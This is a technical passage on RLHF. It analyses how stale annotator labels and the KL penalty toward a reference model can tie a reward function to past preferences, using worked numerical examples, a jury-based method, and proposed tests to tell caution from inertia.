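Old labels can also pull the reward function toward past preferences. Suppose 300 earlier annotators gave 100 labels each, and 30% of those labels favoured the new response over the old one. Another 100 current annotators give 100 labels each, and 60% favour the new response. The pooled share is 37.5%, so the old response gets the higher reward. Weighting annotators equally doesn't change this, because everyone gave the same number of labels. At these rates, the new response would get the higher reward only if there were more than twice as many current labels as old ones.

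Labels can change because annotators have new instructions, a different interface or more fatigue, even if their values have stayed the same. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that datasets often include timestamps, which would let a developer look for shifts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. Giving successive cohorts the same pairs under the same instructions would separate changes in judgement from changes in the material.

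Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, proposes a way to replace the annotators without retraining the whole system. As in the method of Noothigattu and colleagues, each annotator's reward function ranks the language model's candidate answers before a vote. Freedman calls the voting annotators a "jury". The developer learns a few shared reward components once and describes each annotator by a set of weights on them. To update the jury, the developer asks new people a small number of questions and fits only their weights.

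Freedman tested juries of 30 simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, and a mixed jury drawn equally from all three. The simulated people differed in how much they valued care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. The table identifies by number the answer that won most often over 200 random juries. Where two numbers appear, the winner depended on which of four voting rules Freedman used.

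| Question | 16th century | 20th century | 21st century | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender equality | 6 | 8 | 3 | 6 or 8 |
| Marriage | 4 | 6 | 9 or 1 | 4 or 6 |
| Witchcraft | 3 | 3 | 9 or 4 | 3 |

The mixed jury never chose the 21st-century jury's answer, although its members had equal votes. Freedman set the simulated values by hand, so the experiment illustrates how old cohorts can outvote a new one but does not measure how fast real values change.

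A sliding window limits the problem by dropping jurors after ω periods. If the population's values move by at most δ per period, the window adds at most (ω − 1)δ/2 of error, because jurors joined (ω − 1)/2 periods ago on average. With five yearly cohorts, the limit is 2δ. A one-year window removes this error but leaves a fifth as many jurors, so the jury represents the population less precisely. The bound does not cover two other influences of the past. The reward components stay fixed, so they may miss a concern that nobody had when the developer learned them, and the jury can choose only among answers generated by the existing model.

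### The defence of the status quo

The main reason to stay near the reference is that reward models make mistakes. Raheja and Pochhi describe a common pattern in which the learned reward keeps rising as the policy moves away from the reference, while true quality peaks and then falls. Lambert writes that such over-optimisation can produce nonsensical text, and that most RLHF implementations as of 2026 use a KL penalty. The reference also has skills worth keeping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists fluency, instruction-following and a sense of which responses are reasonable.

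The penalty can let a new response overtake an old one while still holding back nonsense. A response that the reference gives 10% needs a reward lead of about 2.2β to become more likely than one it gives 90%. Nonsense that the reference makes a billion times less likely than the old response needs a lead of about 20.7β. With β just below 0.18, a 60% majority is enough to make the new response more likely than the old one, while the nonsense would need a reward error of about 3.7 to overtake the old one. A developer whose reward model makes smaller errors can therefore change the model's behaviour and still keep out nonsense, although many different nonsense texts together would require a wider margin. The penalty is hardest to defend for good answers that the old model almost never wrote, because it penalises them like nonsense.

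One can also defend a default as a fair fallback. In John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, each party compares a proposal with what happens if they fail to agree, and the solution maximises the product of their gains. In Case 2 from the discussion of utility, three annotators value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, while the other two value A at 0, B at 1 and C at 0.5. If the fallback is C, the solution is B, which benefits everyone. If the fallback is A, any change harms the three who already have their best outcome, so A stays, although it is worthless to the other two. The fallback therefore protects people from losses, even if they owe their advantage only to history. A KL penalty is also a poor substitute for such a fallback, because it does not depend on who gains or loses from a change.

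Supermajority rules offer a closer comparison. If the reference gives the old response probability q and the new one the rest, the new response becomes the more likely one only when its support exceeds

σ(β · log(q/(1 − q)))

For q = 90%, this threshold is 90% at β = 1, 75% at β = 0.5 and 55% at β = 0.1. High thresholds make sense for changes that are hard to reverse, and a threshold above two thirds prevents a group from cycling among three options. Each person's ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps in a cycle, so the steps cannot all have more than two-thirds support. But a legislature sets its threshold openly, according to the type of decision, whereas under the KL penalty the threshold depends on how often an old model gave an answer. At β = 0.5, increasing the old answer's share from 90% to 99% raises the threshold from 75% to 91%, even for a question of style where a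 mistake would be easy to undo.

### Telling caution from inertia

The defence depends on how often the reward model errs far from the reference, how certain current preferences are, and whether the old behaviour has independent support. A developer can measure all three. Each test below varies only the factor in the first column.

| What the developer changes | Result that supports caution | Result that suggests inertia |
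|---|---|---|
| Lowers β, then asks current annotators to compare the outputs | The learned reward rises but human approval falls | Human approval keeps rising |
| Weights the reference's examples by writer | Old behaviour stays common | Old behaviour declines sharply |
| Collects more labels where the policy keeps an old response | Support for the new response fades | Support holds, but the policy does not change |
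| Trains from a second, equally capable reference with the opposite habit | Both runs give similar answers | Each run keeps its own reference's habit |

The last test measures the influence of past data most directly. With 60% support for the new response and β = 1, a reference policy that favours the old response by 90 to 10 produces a policy that gives the new response 14% of the time. If the reference policy instead favours the new response by 90 to 10, the figure is 93%. This gap of 79 percentage points comes entirely from the reference policy, and it shrinks to 13 points at β = 0.1. The two reference policies must be equally fluent and accurate, because otherwise the gap would also reflect their difference in skill.

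The third test checks whether the pull weakens as evidence about current preferences grows. If 60% of 50 independent labels favour the new response, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and keeping the old response for now is reasonable. With 5,000 labels the standard error is 0.7 points, and uncertainty about the majority no longer justifies keeping it. A fixed β gives the new response the same 14% probability in both cases. A developer who uses the penalty as a precaution should relax it on prompts where current preferences are well measured and fresh human checks confirm the reward, and keep it strong where either condition is unmet.
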